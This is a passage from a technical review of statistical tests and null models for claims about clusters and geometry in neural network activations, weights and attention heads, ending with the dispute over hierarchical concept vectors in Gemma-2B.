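Wu and colleagues recover some of the lost power by choosing merges at random, with probability proportional to exp(−d/τ), where d is the distance between the two clusters. They set τ to a fixed fraction, usually 0.10, of the average d over the possible merges. For the four points on a line, the average is 1.83, so τ is 0.183. The first merge joins A and B with probability 52%, B and C with 30%, and C and D with 18%. The other three possible merges have a combined probability of about 0.2%.

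Because the researcher knows these probabilities, the test can account for the clustering by weighting each alternative dataset by the probability that it would have led to the same merges, rather than using a sharp boundary like the edge of S. The null hypothesis at each merge is that all items in the two clusters have the same true mean. The method works with any linkage and doesn't require knowing the noise variance, but it too assumes independent Gaussian noise, and its main version assumes equal variance in every dimension.

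Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets, each with 30 points and no clusters, and tested merges until one failed. This procedure reported more than one cluster in 60.8% of the datasets with ordinary p-values and in 0.55% with theirs, well under the 5% target. When there were two true clusters, their test detected the difference more often than the method of Gao and colleagues, except for small differences under single linkage.

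The researcher loses some accuracy in the tree. With two clusters six standard deviations apart, a setting of 0.10 gave clusters about as good as those from ordinary clustering, but at 0.25 the quality fell sharply. The test can also miss real groups. On the penguin data, most of 100 runs found two clusters, although there are three species.

### Shapes that fail the test without containing clusters

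SigClust defines a single cluster as a single Gaussian, so a small p-value can also mean that the data form one non-Gaussian group. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the test rejects the null for points spread evenly over a disc. The 1,000 evenly spaced animal names are a simpler example. Splitting their line in half leaves a quarter of the sum of squares within the halves, so the index is 0.25, whereas a Gaussian along one direction gives 0.36. With 1,000 items, the indices simulated under the null vary by only about 0.01, so the test decisively rejects a single Gaussian.

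The same calculation works for other shapes. The third column of the table is the large-sample index of a Gaussian with the same variances as the data.

| Data without clusters | 2-means index | Matching Gaussian | Does SigClust reject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly filled line | 0.25 | 0.36 | Yes |
| Ring | 0.59 | 0.68 | Yes |
| Half of a ring | 0.32 | 0.46 | Yes |
| Line with moderately heavy tails (Laplace distribution) | 0.50 | 0.36 | No |
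| 999 Gaussian items and one item 100 standard deviations away | 0.09 | 0.36 | Yes |

Rings and curves are a realistic concern for activations, because days of the week could form a ring and dates an arc. Heavy tails, meaning more extreme values than a Gaussian has, can push the index in either direction. Moderately heavy tails raise it, so the test doesn't reject even though the data are not Gaussian. Very heavy tails can lower it, because k-means puts a few extreme items in one cluster and everything else in the other. A researcher can check for this by looking at the cluster sizes and repeating the test without the longest vectors.

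In a large sample, even a trivial departure from the Gaussian shape can be enough to reject the null, because the simulated indices vary so little. With 200,000 independent items along a line, they vary by less than 0.001. The real index and the average simulated index together are more informative than the p-value alone.

Valk and Cybis (2018), in *U-Statistical Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, make the same objection to SigClust and propose a test without the Gaussian null. Their test compares distances between groups with distances within them, takes the most extreme of all possible splits into two, and corrects for the number of splits, which is 511 for ten items. The correction treats the splits as independent, which they are not. The test also uses a normal approximation that relies on many weakly related dimensions, a condition that strongly anisotropic activations may not meet.

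Selective inference does not rule out a continuum either. Its null hypothesis is that two clusters have the same true mean, but the small and large halves of the animal line have different means even if no gap separates them. The result also depends on the assumed noise level. Splitting the line in the middle gives p = 0.22 when the noise level is the standard deviation of the whole line, and p = 0.002 when it is half that.

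### The dip test

The dip test, which J. A. Hartigan and P. M. Hartigan published in 1985, addresses gaps more directly. Its null hypothesis is that a set of numbers comes from a distribution of any shape with a single peak. The test statistic, called the dip, is the largest vertical distance between the cumulative distribution of the data (the share of items at or below each value) and that of the best-fitting single-peaked distribution. For the evenly spaced animal names, the dip is 1/2,000, the smallest value possible with 1,000 items. For two tight groups of equal size, it approaches the maximum of 0.25. A researcher gets a p-value by comparing the dip with dips from simulated uniform data.

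The dip test does not reject a single cluster for the evenly filled line, the heavy tails or the lone outlier, because none of them has a second peak. A dip test rejection therefore rules out several explanations that a SigClust rejection leaves open.

The dip test works on only one dimension, and choosing that dimension can bring back the problem of using the data twice. If we split 100 items of isotropic noise in 2,048 dimensions into random halves and project every item onto the line between the two means, the halves land about nine standard deviations apart, because each item contributed to its own group's mean. The dip test then finds two peaks in pure noise.

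Holding data back works for the dip test. The researcher finds the direction with one set of items and applies the test to the projections of a new set. The new items need no cluster labels, so they don't influence the groups or the direction. The failed remedy lacks this independence because it assigns the held-back items to clusters before comparing the clusters' means.

Rings and arcs can still produce a false split. Points spread evenly around a ring pile up at both ends when projected onto a line, so the dip test rejects a single peak. Plotting the held-back items on two components would reveal the ring or arc. For an arc, the researcher can then measure each item's position along the curve and apply the dip test to those positions.

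### Tokens from the same document

All the tests so far assume the items are independent draws. Tokens from the same document aren't independent, because they share a topic, an author and a style, and neighbouring tokens share most of the context the network has processed. If 1,000 tokens come from ten documents, each document may form its own clump. SigClust can then reject a single Gaussian even if documents in general vary smoothly, and the clumps would be in different places if we sampled ten new documents.

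Correlation between tokens from the same document can greatly reduce the information in a sample. If each document contributes m tokens and any two of them have correlation ρ, then n tokens determine a mean only as precisely as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 100 tokens per document and a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 tokens are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. Repeated occurrences of one word cause the same problem, because they share a token embedding even when they come from different documents.

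The simplest remedy is to keep one token per document and repeat the test with different random choices of token. A researcher who needs all the tokens can instead change the simulation to draw a random vector for each artificial document and then add variation for each token, with both variances estimated from the data. Any resampling or permutation should move whole documents, and held-back data should come from documents not used in the clustering. Statisticians have also begun to adapt selective inference after clustering to dependent data, and *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) cites some of this work.

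### From gene expression to activations

Researchers developed most of these tests for biology. Huang and colleagues and Kimes and colleagues demonstrate theirs on tumours, Gao and colleagues on penguins and blood cells, Wu and colleagues on penguins, and Chen and Witten on cells and handwritten digits. None of them uses neural network activations, so it is uncertain how well the tests work on such data.

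Dalvi and colleagues found a branch in BERT that joins percentages with sums of money. Two clusters of average size in their data contain about 420 of the 210,000 tokens. For a branch of that size, the rule of Kimes and colleagues would set a cutoff of about 0.0001, so the researcher would need more than 10,000 simulated datasets, and every node above the branch would have to pass first. Testing this branch on its own could take only 99 simulations if the researcher chose it before looking at the tree, drew one token per news article and simulated from a Gaussian with the same variances.

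## Shuffled and matched null models for activations

Null models for activations include Gaussians with the same variances as the real data, permutations of part of the data, and rewired versions of a graph built from it. Any property of the real data that the null lacks could explain a low p-value. A good null therefore removes only the claimed structure and keeps everything else that could produce the pattern.

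Suppose a network's activation vectors for 500 animal names and 500 tool names form two clusters that depend only on whether the word comes first or twentieth in its sentence. If 400 of the animals and 100 of the tools come first, the clusters match the two categories for 80% of the words. Permuting the category labels freely lowers the match to about 51%, and 99 such permutations give p = 0.01. Permuting labels only among words in the same position always leaves the match at 80%, so p = 1. The restricted permutation shows that position explains the entire relationship between clusters and categories that the free permutation detected.

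*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a similar rule for testing claims that a network uses some variable. The control should match the properties that could produce the effect anyway but remove the variable's identity, and researchers should check whatever the match missed. In the experiments, language models answered questions that came with a note that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, then explained their answers. In one model, Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction in activation space that predicted which option the expert had named. Intervening on this direction changed the model's output more than intervening on random directions with matched geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The random directions were not fitted, so they could not show how much of the effect came from fitting. In clustering,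 every projection, choice of layer and choice of cluster number made on the real data therefore has to be repeated on the null data.

### What each null keeps

| Null model | Keeps | Destroys | What could still explain a low p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted labels | All activations and the size of each category | Every link between items and labels | A third property linked to both, such as word frequency |
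| Each dimension shuffled separately across items | The values in each dimension | Correlations between dimensions | A single stretched cloud |
| Gaussian with matched covariance | Means, variances and correlations | All other features of the shape | A ring, an arc or heavy tails |
| Random rotation of one set of vectors | Distances within the set | Its alignment with the neurons or with another set | Two sets that share one dominant direction |
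| Circular shift of each sequence | The sequence's values and nearly all of their order | Alignment between sequences | A trend with position that all sequences share |
| Degree-preserving rewiring of a neighbour graph | Each item's number of neighbours | Which items are neighbours | Almost any smooth cloud, because an item's neighbours tend to be near each other |
| Maximum-entropy surrogate | Chosen means and covariances | All other structure | Outliers and other non-Gaussian shapes |

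Shuffling the unembedding vectors among tokens is a form of label permutation. None of these nulls tests whether training produced a structure, because that test requires a network with randomized weights.

Shuffling each dimension separately is easy, but the resulting null model is often too weak. For example, the single Gaussian cloud in 2,048 dimensions with half of its variance in one direction has a 2-means index of about 0.68. If that direction runs diagonally across all the coordinates, shuffling removes it and the index rises to nearly 1, so the test wrongly rejects the hypothesis of a single cloud. If the direction coincides with one coordinate, shuffling preserves it and the test doesn't reject. The result therefore depends on the cloud's orientation, which has nothing to do with whether it contains clusters.

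Shuffling the scores on the principal components avoids this problem, because those scores are already uncorrelated. But if two clusters are separated along the first component, every shuffled copy keeps the gap between them, so the test cannot detect it. A Gaussian with matched covariance has the same variance along that component but no gap.

Randomly rotating the whole activation matrix can test claims about individual neurons, such as the claim that each cluster has its own neuron. It can't test the clusters themselves, because it leaves every Euclidean and cosine distance unchanged. Rotating only one of two sets of vectors tests whether the sets are aligned.

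Circular shifts, which suit sequences, move each neuron's activations along the text by a random number of tokens and wrap the end round to the beginning. Suppose two unrelated neurons each keep the same value for 100 tokens at a time over a text of 1,000 tokens. Each has only ten independent values, so a correlation of 0.33 between them could easily arise by chance. If a researcher shuffles individual tokens, chance correlations have a standard deviation of only 0.03, and 0.33 looks like overwhelming evidence that the neurons are related. Circular shifts avoid this mistake because they keep the long constant stretches. But they move the first token's activations into the middle of the text, so a researcher should leave those in place if they are unusual.

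Maximum-entropy surrogates come from neuroscience, where recordings often have three axes: time, neurons and experimental conditions. The surrogates match the real means and covariances along the chosen axes and are otherwise as random as possible. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* describes the method, which Elsayed and Cunningham developed because many apparent patterns in large recordings follow from simple correlations. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* uses three versions with progressively more constraints, and the weakest matches only the covariances across time.

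For activations, the axes could be token position, network dimension and text. But a surrogate that also matches the covariances between items would be unsuitable for testing clusters of those items. The covariances largely determine which items are close together, so the surrogate would contain the clusters too.

A test can fail to reject the null because there are too few signals. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, rotating patterns of neural activity passed the maximum-entropy test, but not after the researchers reduced the number of neurons to match the smaller number of muscle and movement signals.

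Matching a nuisance quantity in the null model controls for it better than dividing the score by it. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, split the information that two sources give about a target into parts, including a redundant part that either source provides alone and a synergistic part that requires both. Adding noise to one simulated system changed it from mainly synergistic to mainly redundant, although the relationship between sources and target stayed the same. Dividing each part by the total information did not prevent the switch. The researchers therefore generate random systems with the same total information and report where the real system ranks among them. Dividing Gromov's δ by the diameter has the same weakness as dividing by the total information.

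### Autoencoder features that fire together

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder features that fire together also point in similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and recorded which of about 16,000 features fired in each block of 256 tokens. They grouped the features into "lobes" by how often they fired in the same blocks, without using the features' directions. When they split the features into two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text.

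Next, they clustered the features by direction and measured the adjusted mutual information (AMI) between the two partitions, which was 954 standard deviations above the average for permuted labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. Its accuracy on held-out features was 74 standard deviations above the accuracy with random directions. They conclude that the lobes are "real and not a statistical fluke".

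These tests rule out chance, but the AMI itself, not the 954 standard deviations, measures how strong the agreement is. With 16,000 features in two equal clusters, the AMI of permuted labels has a standard deviation of only about 0.00006. An AMI of 0.06 would therefore reach 954 standard deviations, yet it would mean that 64% of the features fell in matching clusters, compared with 50% by chance.

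Both nulls also remove every link between firing and direction, including uninteresting ones that may be due to how often features fire. Li and colleagues measured co-firing with the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. The phi between a feature that fires in 1% of blocks and one that fires in 50% can't exceed 0.10, so this measure tends to group features that fire about equally often. An appendix shows that a feature's frequency is also related to where its direction lies among the principal components of the activations. A stricter null would permute the lobe labels only among features with similar frequencies.

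Even if the result passed that test, it would not show that the lobes are separate, because both clusterings could split a continuum from code to prose near the middle.

Li and colleagues tested the null hypothesis that the feature cloud as a whole is an isotropic Gaussian. They rejected it because the variances along successive principal components fall off roughly as a power law, most steeply in the middle layers. This shows that the cloud is anisotropic but not that it has clusters, since a single Gaussian can also be anisotropic.

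They also compared the cloud's entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, with that of a Gaussian with matched covariance. This is a much better null, since anisotropy can't produce a difference. But a ring or heavy tails would also lower the entropy, so a deficit is not specific to clusters. The published formula for the Gaussian's entropy also omits a factor of one half before the sum of the log eigenvalues. The paper defines its "clustering entropy" as the shortfall from the Gaussian, then contradicts this definition by describing the middle layers as both strongly clustered and low in clustering entropy. A simple remedy would be to simulate Gaussian data with the same covariance and number of points, and apply the same entropy estimate to the simulated data and the activations.

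When a projection is fitted to labels, the null model needs to include the fitting step. Li and colleagues looked for parallelograms such as *man* is to *woman* as *king* is to *queen*, and at first found mostly noise. They then applied linear discriminant analysis, which uses labels for the word relations to find a projection that tightens each labelled group relative to the distances between groups. The clusters became much clearer. But with fewer word pairs than dimensions, such a projection can make tight clusters even from arbitrary labels. Refitting it to scrambled labels, or testing it on word pairs left out of the fit, would show how much of the improvement is real.

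### 141 hypotheses under stricter nulls

In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) shows how much can depend on the choice of null. Kendiukhov studied scGPT and Geneformer, two networks trained on gene activity in individual cells. Their vectors for genes can be analysed much like vectors for words. A program driven by a language model proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about the geometry of these vectors, using data from immune tissue and two lung datasets.

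About 40 hypotheses had results in the predicted direction, and roughly 27 of those passed their main null. Fewer than 15 passed the strictest test, in which a result had to exceed the 95th percentile of every null. On average, the signal passed this test in immune tissue but not in either set of lung data.

With 141 independent tests at the 5% level, about seven would pass by chance even if no hypothesis were true. Requiring agreement across several tissues reduces false positives, but the program also chose new hypotheses based on earlier results, which increases them. So the surviving findings are more credible than the rest, but still need testing on new data.

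Genes that are active in the same cells tend to have similar vectors, whether or not one regulates the other, and one of the nulls controlled for this. Kendiukhov first found that a distance based on random walks between neighbouring genes identified regulatory pairs better than Euclidean distance did, by 0.017 in AUROC (the probability that a measure ranks a random regulatory pair above a random unrelated one). When Kendiukhov permuted labels only among pairs with similar co-activity and similar numbers of neighbours, the improvement shrank to 0.008 and was no longer significant in two of the three datasets.

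The best-supported finding came from combining clusters in the neighbour graph with a database of which genes activate or repress which others. This improved AUROC by 0.094 and beat its nulls in all 22 tests. Adding more biological annotations raised the improvement to as much as 0.134, but progressively fewer data splits passed the strict nulls, until none did. The evidence weakened because the extra annotations were partly correlated with the properties that the nulls kept.

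Another of the study's results shows that null models can't always be ranked from weak to strict. Kendiukhov looked for loops among the gene vectors and compared the results with those from copies in which each dimension was shuffled separately. The loops were significant in 11 of scGPT's 12 layers for one set of lung data, and in all 12 for the other two datasets. When the null model rewired the neighbour graph but kept each gene's number of neighbours, none of 24 tests was significant. Kendiukhov concludes that the loops depend on exactly which genes are neighbours.

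Both comparisons are hard to interpret. With only 20 shuffled copies per condition, a Monte Carlo p-value can't fall below 0.048, so the smaller p-values in the paper must rest on pooling or on an assumption about the null distribution. Also, if the vectors were shuffled before being reduced to 20 principal components, rather than after, anisotropy could account for some of the difference.

The rewiring null may have the opposite problem, because rewiring can create loops. If 350 genes are evenly spaced around a ring and each is linked to its 12 nearest neighbours, the graph has 1,751 independent loops. Triangles of linked genes fill in all of them except the ring itself. Random rewiring leaves only about 220 triangles, so more than 1,500 loops remain unfilled. A perfect ring could then score no higher than its rewired copies on a measure that adds up all loops, depending on how the researcher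 turns the rewired graph back into distances.

### Shuffled weights

Earlier work applies the same reasoning to clusters in a network's weights rather than its activations. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) treats each neuron as a point in a graph and the absolute size of each weight as the strength of a link. The researchers trained small image classifiers and pruned them, setting 90% of the weights to zero. They then divided each network into four clusters and measured the fraction of each cluster's total link strength that leads outside it. The average of this fraction over the clusters is their "n-cut" score divided by four. For comparison, they shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times, which preserves the number of zeros and the sizes of the other weights.

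The table covers three image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs of objects (CIFAR-10). Dropout is a training method that randomly switches off neurons.

| Training | Links leading outside, trained | Links leading outside, shuffled | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50.0% | 51.1% | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST, dropout | 46.0% | 51.0% | 10 of 10 |
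| Fashion-MNIST | 47.0% | 49.8% | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 43.2% | 50.3% | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.5% | 50.0% | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 46.0% | 49.9% | 9 of 10 |

Untrained networks score between 58% and 61%, and networks trained on MNIST score much lower. Comparison with the shuffles shows that sparsity and the sizes of the weights account for nearly all of that drop, so comparing trained networks only with untrained ones would greatly overstate how much training increased modularity. For MNIST without dropout, the remaining difference is about one percentage point, though it is statistically significant in most of the networks. On CIFAR-10 without dropout, the trained networks were on average less clustered than their own shuffles.

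The result also depends on the number of clusters. With two clusters instead of four, none of the MNIST or Fashion-MNIST networks beat all their shuffles, while 9 of 10 CIFAR-10 networks did, with or without dropout.

The researchers also used a stricter null that shuffles only the nonzero weights, which preserves the pattern of connections left by pruning. All ten Fashion-MNIST networks trained without dropout were more modular than every ordinary shuffle, but none was more modular than every stricter shuffle, and their p-values ranged from 0.034 to 0.252. Much of their modularity therefore lies in which connections survived pruning. In the MNIST networks trained without dropout, the surviving connections were on average arranged less modularly than random ones, but most of these networks were still more modular than their ordinary shuffles because of where the larger weights were.

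In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues extended the work to larger networks, using 12 clusters. Six well-known image classifiers were more clustered than almost all of their 100 shuffles, but a medium-sized network trained on CIFAR-10 usually was not, except with certain combinations of dropout and pruning. They also trained networks on pairs of images that could be processed separately before a final step. Relative to their shuffles, these networks were more clustered than networks trained on pairs from the same class, which is a useful check that the measure can detect modularity where it is expected.

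Neither kind of shuffle preserves each neuron's total link strength. If a few neurons have much stronger links than the rest, the shuffles spread that strength more evenly, which could affect the score. A null model that preserved these totals would rule out that effect.

### Nulls for attention heads

Attention heads can look alike for reasons unrelated to how they process words. In models that generate text, a causal mask prevents each token from attending to later ones. Many heads also attend mostly to certain positions. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) lists heads that attend to nearby tokens or to tokens at a fixed distance, and "broadcast" patterns in which most tokens attend to the first token or to special markers. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) reports that nearly all heads in the last layers have similar column-shaped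 attention maps.

The mask alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose two heads process a text of 100 tokens, and each independently divides every token's attention at random among the positions the mask allows. Their attention weights still have a correlation of about 0.50 across the allowed positions, because tokens near the start can attend to only a few positions, so their weights are large in both heads. If both heads also give 60% of their attention to the first token, the correlation rises to about 0.99. Removing the first token's column and rescaling each row to sum to 1 brings it back to about 0.50.

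Researchers have chosen clusters of heads in several ways that do not account for this. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) clusters 20 top-ranked heads in each of 17 models by average linkage, using one minus the correlation as the distance. It cuts the tree at 0.50, and on full causal grids the mask alone could bring unrelated heads close to that cutoff. The study also compares how common two template patterns are among the top 20 heads and among all heads in the same model, which does help account for patterns that most heads share.

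*Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) divides the heads of image models into two and four clusters. These models have no causal mask, but their heads can still share positional biases, and the clustering method penalises unequal cluster sizes. For a second protein model, ESM-C, *Induction Meets Biology* found that the silhouette score supported two clusters of heads and the elbow method supported three. It kept three because they were easier to interpret. One of the three contains heads that attend at a fixed relative position. Katzy and colleagues judged by eye whether their clusters captured recurring patterns. A fixed cutoff, a validity index or a convincing interpretation can't show how similar the heads would be if they shared only positional biases.

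A shuffle across texts can show this:

1. Cut many texts to the same number of tokens and record each head's attention grid for each text.
2. For each head separately, permute the texts, so that one head's grid for text 1 comes from text 37 and another's comes from text 12.
3. Repeat the whole clustering on the shuffled grids, at least 99 times.

The shuffle preserves each head's mask, position preferences, attention to the first token and sharpness of attention. It removes only the correlation between heads that depends on the particular text. Two heads that both attend to the previous token will be about as correlated after shuffling as before. If both attend to earlier occurrences of the current word, their correlation should fall, because the repeated words are in different places in different texts. A cluster that also appears in the shuffled data can still be a product of training,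 but it shows that the heads have similar position preferences, not that they respond to the same content.

Two heads that attend to full stops would also lose their similarity after the shuffle, since full stops fall in different places in each text. If the claim is about meaning or grammar, the researcher can restrict the shuffle to texts with punctuation and special markers in the same positions, such as sentences generated from one template.

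The random-token test that Katzy and colleagues ran on StarCoder2 changes the input instead. They compared the random-token grids with the real ones by eye, and clustering both in the same way would make the comparison quantitative. But random tokens are unlike anything in the training data, so the heads may change how much attention they give to the first token. Shuffling across texts avoids this risk because every grid comes from real text.

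## The dispute over hierarchical concept geometry in Gemma

Park and colleagues claim that a language model's unembedding vectors encode the hierarchy of concepts as right angles. Critics got the same pictures from lists of nonsense words. Park's team then added baselines that changed what could be concluded from the original result. Short calculations explain most of the disputed numbers, including some that neither side calculated.

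### A right angle between parent and child

The main experiments use Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google with a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and unembedding vectors of 2,048 dimensions. Park and colleagues first whiten these vectors, which means that they subtract the mean and rescale the space until the vocabulary has a variance of 1 in every direction. The unembedding vector γ(y) of token y becomes

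g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) × (γ(y) − mean of γ)

Whitening doesn't change the model's predictions if the final activation vector is rescaled in the opposite way, because every token's score then shifts by the same amount.

The researchers look for a vector for *animal* that, when added to the final activation vector, makes animal words more probable without favouring one kind of animal over another. Adding a vector ℓ changes the log-odds between tokens y₁ and y₀ by ℓ · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)), so g(*dog*) and g(*parrot*) must have the same dot product with the animal vector. They choose the vector's length so that this dot product equals the length squared.

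A right angle follows. If the mammal vector is an average of mammal words, it has the same dot product with the animal vector as each of those words does, so

ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = ‖ℓ(animal)‖² − ‖ℓ(animal)‖² = 0

The mammal vector is then the animal vector plus a vector perpendicular to it. Park and colleagues prove this for any vectors that meet their definition exactly. They also prove related results, such as that the animal vector is perpendicular to the difference between the bird and mammal vectors.

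To test the prediction, they took groups of synonyms from WordNet and added to each group all the words below it in the hierarchy, along with plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept groups with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun groups and 364 verb groups. For each group they estimated a vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the group's words have a high average and little spread. This vector is similar to the average of the vectors for the group's words.

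Their first check tested whether the vectors were just fitting noise. They estimated each vector from 70% of a group's words and projected the other 30% onto it, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. The held-out members came out near 1 and random words near 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the held-out members fell to about 0. So the words in most WordNet groups share a component, and a vector fitted to some of them also fits the rest, but this check doesn't test the right angles.

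### The intervention

Park and colleagues then tested whether adding a parent vector affects its child concepts. They took a contrast between two parent concepts, such as the animal vector minus the plant vector, normalized it and added it to the final activation vector. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the resulting change in log-odds over pairs of words.

| Contrast added | Change between its own words | Contrast below it | Change between those words |
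|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The pattern looks like what the theory predicts, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The change in log-odds is the dot product given earlier, which depends only on the model's last matrix. It is therefore the same in every context, and the researchers could calculate it without running any text through the model. The pattern doesn't show whether the earlier layers ever move the activation vector along such a direction.

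The small averages for the children are also close to what an arbitrary direction would give. After whitening, the vocabulary's dot products with any vector of length 1 have a standard deviation of 1, so the difference between two random tokens averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1.41. The child contrasts have standard deviations of 1.14 to 1.54. A typical mammal–reptile pair shifts by about 1.2, which changes the odds between the two tokens by a factor of 3.4. The balance between mammals and reptiles therefore holds only on average.

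The parent effects are large, but the researchers measured them on the same words they had used to estimate the vectors. Suppose each parent were a list of 100 unrelated tokens, represented by their average. A whitened vector has a mean squared length of 2,048, so each average would have a squared length of about 20.5, and the difference between the two averages would have a length of about √41, or 6.4. Adding that difference, scaled to length 1, would change the log-odds between the two lists by 6.4 on average, which is more than the change between plants and animals. With 500 tokens per list, the change would be 2.9. The parent effects therefore need to be compared with those from shuffled vectors, using the real group sizes, or measured again on held-out words.

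### Feelings and nonsense

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* applied Park's code to word lists, written by ChatGPT, that should not show the predicted geometry. One list sorted emotion words under headings such as joy, sadness and anger. Another had five categories of roughly 100 unrelated words each. The first category included *toaster*, *penguin* and *submarine*.

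The critics plotted joy words in the plane of the sadness vector and the vector for all emotions. They expected joy to point away from sadness, but the plot had the same kind of right angle as the plots of animals. Plots of the nonsense categories also had this right angle. In a longer version of the argument, the critics got similar plots from an unembedding matrix filled with random numbers.

Their explanation is that random vectors in many dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal (at right angles). If we rotate the space so that one of two random length-1 vectors in d dimensions lies along an axis, their cosine is the other vector's coordinate on that axis. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine has a mean of 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√d. In 2,048 dimensions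 that is 0.022, and 95% of random pairs are within 2.5 degrees of a right angle.

The critics made a similar objection to a second claim, that a set of categories forms a polytope, a solid shape with one category vector at each corner. Any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle. Likewise, five random points in 2,048 dimensions form the corners of a four-dimensional shape, whatever they stand for. Park replied that the contribution there was to give concept vectors a definite length, and that the theory also predicts that each category's words gather at their own corner. Park acknowledged that the words are somewhat dispersed in practice.

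The critics are right about polytopes, but random near-orthogonality can't explain the relation between parent and child. Suppose the child vector c and the parent vector p are unrelated and so nearly at right angles. Subtracting p from c then gives a vector that points partly away from p, and

cos(c − p, p) = −‖p‖ / √(‖c‖² + ‖p‖²)

For vectors of equal length, this cosine is −0.71, an angle of 135 degrees. A parent and child with a cosine near 0 on this test must be related in some way.

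### Why unrelated words can pass the test

The critics came closer to the reason with an example of six tokens, the letters a to f. They assumed that whitening makes the six vectors orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and any two are at right angles. They then put a, b and c in one category, made a subcategory containing only a, and argued that the predicted relations hold even for this meaningless hierarchy.

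As they wrote it, the example contains an error. They represented a category by the sum of its letters' vectors, and with sums the parent–child relation fails:

(a + b + c) · (a − (a + b + c)) = 1 − 3 = −2

With averages, the parent is (a + b + c)/3. Its dot product with a and its squared length are both 1/3, so their difference is 0 and the relation holds. Averages are closer to what Park's estimator calculates, so the argument still works after the correction.

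It also works for categories of any size. Let a parent category contain N tokens with orthonormal vectors, and let p be their average. Its squared length is N × (1/N)², or 1/N. Every token in the category has a dot product of 1/N with p, because it contributes that share of the average. If a child category contains any n of these tokens, its average c must have the same dot product with p, so

(c − p) · p = 1/N − 1/N = 0

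The calculation requires only that the child's tokens are a subset of the parent's and that every token has the same dot product with the parent vector, so the meaning of the words doesn't matter. Park's theory also requires equal dot products, as a sign that every animal word is equally "animal". But unrelated words meet this requirement too, because an average gives each of them the same weight.

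The vectors for Gemma's 256,000 tokens can't all be at right angles to one another in 2,048 dimensions, but those for the words in one category can come close. In the second version of their paper, Park and colleagues derive a similar result for random Gaussian vectors. Their example has a parent category containing *dog*, *sandwich*, *running*, *France*, *scientist* and *diamond*, and a child category containing the first three.

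### Park's reply

Park pointed out that the critics had never estimated a joy vector. Their plot used the plane of sadness and all emotions, so it could not show how joy relates to sadness. When Park estimated both vectors from the critics' own word lists, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, about ten times the spread expected for random vectors. The cosine between sadness and the difference of the two was 0.68. Joy and sadness therefore point in somewhat similar directions, probably because both lists consist of emotion words.

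Park also agreed that the first version of the paper had too few baselines. In the second version, Park and colleagues compare the real parent–child cosines with two baselines. One replaces each parent with a randomly chosen concept. The other keeps the WordNet groups but shuffles the unembedding vectors among the tokens, so each group becomes a set of unrelated vectors. They ran the shuffled baseline twice, once with all of a group's tokens and once with 70% of them, drawn independently for each group.

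The third column below applies the averaging argument to unrelated tokens. The calculation assumes that the child has 40% as many tokens as its parent and, for the random parent, that the two vectors have equal length.

| Parent and child | Tokens used | Calculated cosine for unrelated tokens | Result in Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real child, random parent | All | −0.71 | Far from 0 |
| Shuffled vectors | All | 0 | Near 0 |
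| Shuffled vectors | Independent 70% samples | −0.21 | Around −0.2 |
| Real vectors | All | 0 | Near 0 |
| Real vectors | Independent 70% samples | −0.21 | Near 0 |

The random parents show that the result doesn't come from a general tendency towards right angles, but they are a weak test of whether it depends on meaning. Subtracting any unrelated vector moves the cosine far below 0, and shuffled parent and child groups pass the same test as long as one group contains the other.

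With all the tokens, the results are the same for the real and shuffled vectors. The original finding was therefore no evidence that Gemma's geometry reflects meaning, since any nested sets of words would have produced the same result.

Sampling the parent's and child's tokens independently separates real concepts from unrelated tokens. About 30% of the child's sampled tokens are now missing from the parent's sample, which also contains tokens that the child's sample lacks. For unrelated tokens, the dot product of parent and child stays at 1/N on average, while the squared length of the parent rises to 1/(0.7N) because it averages fewer tokens. The dot product minus the squared length is therefore negative, and the cosine falls to about −0.2. For the real vectors, the cosine stays near 0 because animal words share a component that is present in any 70% of them, so the choice of words matters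 much less.

A cosine near 0 in this version therefore supports the conclusions that the words in a group share a component that is large compared with the noise left after averaging, and that the child has about as much of it as the parent. If mammal words had much more of the animal component than other animal words, the cosine for mammals would be clearly positive. But if sibling groups together make up the parent, the parent's average is the weighted average of theirs, so their deviations from it must cancel out. A mean cosine near 0 over many groups is therefore partly automatic, and the informative result is that the cosines for individual groups are close to 0.

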